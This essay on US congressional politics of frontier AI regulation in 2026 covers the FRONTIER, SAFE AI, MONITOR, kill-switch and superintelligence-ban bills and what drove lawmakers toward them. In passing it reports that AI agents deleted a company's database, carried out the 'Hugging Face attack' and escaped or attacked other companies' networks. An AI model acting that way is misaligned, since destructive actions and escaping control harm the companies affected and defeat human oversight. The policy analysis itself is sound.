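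A week later Lieu (2026) gave his reasons at length in *AI is already too powerful*. Besides the Hugging Face attack, he described an AI agent that had deleted a software company's database in April. He also noted that on June 12 the Commerce Department had used an export-control directive against Anthropic's two most powerful models because it considered their safeguards too weak. The directive took both models offline. Lieu thought this proved that the government needed something between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. In 2024 he had said that fear of advanced models was not enough and that he needed to know the specific harm, and the events of 2026 gave him an example.

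Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. It came from their much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered mass layoffs caused by AI and a study of content moderation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, the Washington Examiner reported in June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, describes the FRONTIER Act as the draft's "frontier-oversight core", introduced only seven weeks later. Obernolte and Trahan therefore got a catastrophic-risk bill introduced by separating it from the draft's other subjects, though they kept the preemption of state laws.

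The draft's preemption of state laws divided people who might otherwise have supported it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, according to ArcaMax, but opposed it partly because states had done more on child safety and consumer protection. His group, which was formed to prevent catastrophe, was therefore defending state laws its allies wanted as well as those it wanted itself. That is a real drawback of bundling the issues, even if the terms later improved.

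Mark Warner, by contrast, announced a package on July 21 that combined pre-release safety testing with measures on data centers and consumer AI agents, and a fund for workers changing jobs, according to The Framework (2026), a podcast newsletter.

### The reaction to Jacob Coxon

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months, posted that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade." The post had more than 70 million views by the next day, according to Twin Cities PBS. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction above 10 percent.

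*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action. A few Republicans joined them, including Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, who wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee, a temporary panel set up for one subject. Moran, by contrast, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said that the country needed AI to flourish.

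Bernie Sanders had acted before Coxon, announcing five days earlier that he would seek a pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The resulting bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would create a cabinet-level AI agency and keep the pause in place until the agency had rules and a review process. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. On September 16 Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) and LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

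Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the moment to press for a vote on their year-old testing bill. In a letter to congressional leaders, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" and the damage they could do to computer networks. The quoted passages don't mention extinction. Hawley also told OpenAI that his subcommittee planned to investigate the Hugging Face attack and sent the company 16 questions. He had used much the same method against chatbot companies a year earlier.

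Hawley's request for a vote sounded modest compared with the warnings. In *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "to put a little more process around it".

The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This lawmaker still wanted a select committee, mainly because it would save other committees' staff from learning about AI. One anonymous remark can't show how common the view is, but it deserves some weight because senior minority members usually become chairs when their party wins a majority, and Democrats won both chambers two months later.

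Republican leaders were openly dismissive. Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police" and that the country would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on development. Trump called the danger a "hoax". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, didn't expect any AI measure to get a vote soon. Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out its own rules before Congress put some of them into law.

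Criticism came from the left too. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine the American Prospect, that Coxon had set off a mass panic, a terrible setting for making policy. They ask why Congress doesn't use existing laws, and suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend enormous sums, might want a slowdown for financial reasons. They also warn that letting the largest companies coordinate their pace would create a cartel.

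The cartel warning is a good reason to be careful about what executives ask for. But suspicion of the companies' motives doesn't explain Coxon well, since he gave up his equity, and it doesn't explain the attacks, which happened regardless of anyone's motives. Existing laws can punish a break-in, but they don't clearly require a developer to test a system or keep the means to shut it down. Wimbish and Dayen share Sanders's distrust of large technology companies but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about extinction warnings, which shows that populism can lead people away from concern about extinction risk as well as toward it.

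### Who moved and who did not

The table follows members whose concerns in 2025 are well documented.

| Member | Main concerns about AI in 2025 | Step on advanced AI in 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn (R) | Children and performers | Cosponsored the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill | March |
| Mark Warner (D) | Job losses | Proposed safety testing before release, with other measures | July 21 |
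| Suhas Subramanyam (D) | Job losses | Cosponsored the FRONTIER Act | July 23 |
| Nathaniel Moran (R) | China, and AI that does its own research | Introduced the kill-switch bill | July 23 |
| Ted Lieu (D) | Destructive AI, and many smaller harms | Introduced the kill-switch bill | July 23 |
| Bernie Sanders (I) | Jobs and the power of billionaires; later, loss of control | Announced a bill to ban superintelligence | September 3 |
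| Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Children, liability and testing; for Hawley, also jobs | Pressed for a vote on their testing bill | Mid-September |
| Don Beyer (D) | Loss of control | Released an outline of the SAFE AI Act | November 19 |

Sanders is the most likely case of concern about jobs leading to concern about extinction risk. He came to AI through jobs and corporate power, at first described loss of control as something other people feared, and later proposed the most drastic bill of all. He still combines the two arguments, writing that the future can't be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs." But he had also held a public discussion with Hinton and met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. His anger at the companies probably made him readier to believe the warnings, but he might never have taken up superintelligence if people hadn't talked to him about it directly.

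Blackburn copied the testing program into her own bill in December 2025, before Mythos or the Hugging Face attack, so neither can explain her decision. The bill also had sections on children and copyright. That combination fits spillover fairly well, but she may also have just wanted one bill to cover every AI issue.

Hawley and Blumenthal are a weaker example of concern about children leading to concern about extinction risk than they seem. Their testing bill came before the GUARD Act, so the children's bill can't have led them to the subject. Their record is better evidence that work on child safety doesn't have to draw attention away from extinction risk. The Judiciary Committee's unanimous vote for the GUARD Act in April gave them an easy success, and they still went back to the testing bill, which was harder to pass.

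Warner and Subramanyam, who had focused on jobs, took up frontier AI in the same week as Moran, who had focused on China. Lieu and Beyer had worried about advanced AI for years. If concern about near-term harms had led members on to extinction risk, those with a record on such harms should have moved sooner than the rest, but they did not clearly do so. Subramanyam's interests also remained broad, and in September he and Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses.

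The table lists only people who moved on to extinction risk, so it can't show what share of the members concerned about children did so. Many seem not to have. The GUARD Act attracted far more cosponsors than the testing bill, and by June Blackburn was the only member of the Commerce Committee who had joined the testing bill. Ted Cruz's committee advanced three bills on children and AI that summer. In September he told reporters only that it was "working hard" on a possible markup of AI legislation, if the parties could agree. The children's bills probably did not replace anything Cruz would otherwise have done, because he had opposed restraints on AI developers long before he wrote a chatbot bill.

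When members were demanding action after Coxon's post, the House had only four working days left before the election. Johnson gave some of that time to a bill that would make state utility regulators consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need, and the House passed it on September 16. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), published in Broadband Breakfast the next day, counted 11 AI bills that had left committee without reaching the House floor. A near-term concern did get floor time while frontier AI got none, but dropping the data-center bill would hardly have helped frontier rules, because Johnson opposed them anyway.

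The evidence that these concerns went together is clearer for organizations than for members of Congress. On September 16 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter telling the Senate that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies signed it, along with groups that work on extinction risk. The signers asked for binding federal standards and independent evaluations of advanced AI, and mentioned additional rules on chatbots and children only among other measures that deserve attention.

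The children's and consumer groups signed a letter that put catastrophic risk ahead of their own issues. The letter also asked Congress to let states keep stronger laws, which these groups wanted. Many of them had worked against preemption in 2025, and that shared fight may have made the later alliance easier. But the letter gives the summer's incidents and whistleblowers as the reason for acting, and signing a letter demands little of a group.

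### Why the timing can't credit bundling

Several other causes could explain the change in Congress. In their own statements, members most often cited incidents. Lieu, Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders all mentioned AI agents that had escaped or attacked other companies. Even Warner, who had his own package to promote, said of Congress to the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the remark and reports that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing his own bill to require a shutdown mechanism.

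More capable models mattered too. Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to the Mythos announcement in April, and found it most noticeable among Trump administration officials. Those officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, and few had campaigned on the harm chatbots do to children. If officials who hadn't campaigned on child safety changed their minds after seeing what a model could do, members of Congress could have too.

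Insiders' warnings clearly led more members to speak up. Reuters, in BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), linked the growing calls for rules directly to the Anthropic researchers. But the main bills of July and Sanders's announcement all came before Coxon's post. Even the bill most often connected with Coxon had an earlier history. LaCasse reports that sources told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, which Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune were negotiating. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected it as early as the following week. But aides told Roll Call that it built on a bill Klobuchar and Thune had moved through committee in the previous Congress, so Coxon probably made an existing effort more urgent.

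AI companies were also asking for rules, so members who distrusted activists could now cite the industry instead. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation. Within the week, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all supported slowing AI development.

The midterm elections gave members another reason to speak. Bill Foster said AI was consistently among the top issues voters raised with him at home, and many Democrats promised to act in 2027 if they won. Lieu cited a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Voters worried about jobs or electricity bills may have added to this pressure, which would be an indirect spillover, but Foster's remark doesn't show which harms the voters he heard from had in mind.

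Years of outreach by safety groups may also have helped lead members to extinction risk. Moran is the most specific example. Thirteen months after he and Mark Beall agreed at a hearing that AI able to build its own successors was a red line, Beall's AI Policy Network endorsed Moran's kill-switch bill. In the announcement, Beall said that brakes are the reason cars go fast, and Lieu used the same comparison in his August article. The comparison is common, so it proves little about who advised whom, but Beall had plainly kept in touch with members of both parties.

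ControlAI makes a stronger claim for outreach. It says it often meets lawmakers who have never heard of the risks and leaves with their support, but it was reporting on its own success, mostly in Britain. Opponents have also credited the campaigners with influence. David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, though he had just launched his own political committee and had reason to make the other side look powerful.

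Outreach alone is a poor explanation for the timing, because advocates had been visiting offices for years, while the frontier bills arrived in a cluster after the incidents. Outreach is probably a better explanation for how members understood the incidents. A senator who had never heard of loss of control might have treated the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary security failure by OpenAI, but advocates had supplied another interpretation and bills based on it.

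If so, bundling was not necessarily the cause. Beall had talked to members about superintelligence and national security, and ControlAI says it describes extinction "without mincing words". Other advocates had made their case through concerns about children and jobs. Members heard all of them, then saw the same incidents in the same months and faced the same election. Nobody can observe how Congress would have reacted in 2026 if advocates had left out children and jobs. Interviews with staff, or drafts and emails showing when each office first took up loss of control, could separate some of these causes.

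### What Congress had passed by December

Bills on near-term harms had still advanced further than bills on frontier AI safety. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was law, the House had passed the KIDS Act, and the Senate had passed a bill letting people sue over intimate deepfakes. No bill setting safety rules for frontier AI had become law. This gap would be expected if concern about near-term harms drew attention away from extinction risk, but the children's bills also had several years' head start, and congressional leaders were more sympathetic to them.

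The frontier proposals had become much stronger, though. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were pending on December 4: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them with the earlier bills.

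| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main duty on developers | Government's power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Admit government evaluators and meet federal safety standards | Block release, or halt a system in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Obtain approval before release | Refuse approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Undergo independent evaluation, without binding federal standards | Block dangerous models |
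| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Take part in Energy Department tests | Bar release by developers that don't take part |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Keep the ability to shut systems down, and report incidents | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
| Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Stop building superintelligence, and pause advanced development | Enforce the ban and the pause |

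The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what people worried about superintelligence had asked for. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which addresses MIRI's main objection to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the act could in effect ban fully automated AI research, the red line Beall had described to Moran.

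None of the draft bill's three sponsors presented it as a bill about extinction. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Jacobs speaks of public safety, infrastructure and models that hack other companies. Maloy wants clear rules and outside checks, and Beyer cites recent incidents and experts' warnings. None of them mentions children or jobs. The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This might sometimes help people with smaller injuries, but the sponsors didn't use it to broaden the bill's appeal.

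None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. In September the FRONTIER Act still contained its three-year preemption of state laws, which had made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. The coalition that had defended state laws on both children and frontier AI deserves some credit for the preemption's removal, though the Democrats' election victory also made it less necessary to bargain with preemption's supporters. Removing the preemption may have driven away the bill's Republican sponsor, Obernolte, who was not formally a sponsor of the revised version, although Trahan said they were still talking.

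The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Trump administration had gone further than Congress. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing, and that a White House task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

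Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, were also starting a House caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wanted a joint committee of both chambers modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who was leaving Congress, doubted that members would ever regulate an industry that pays for their campaigns. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Democrats will then choose the committee chairs, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them.
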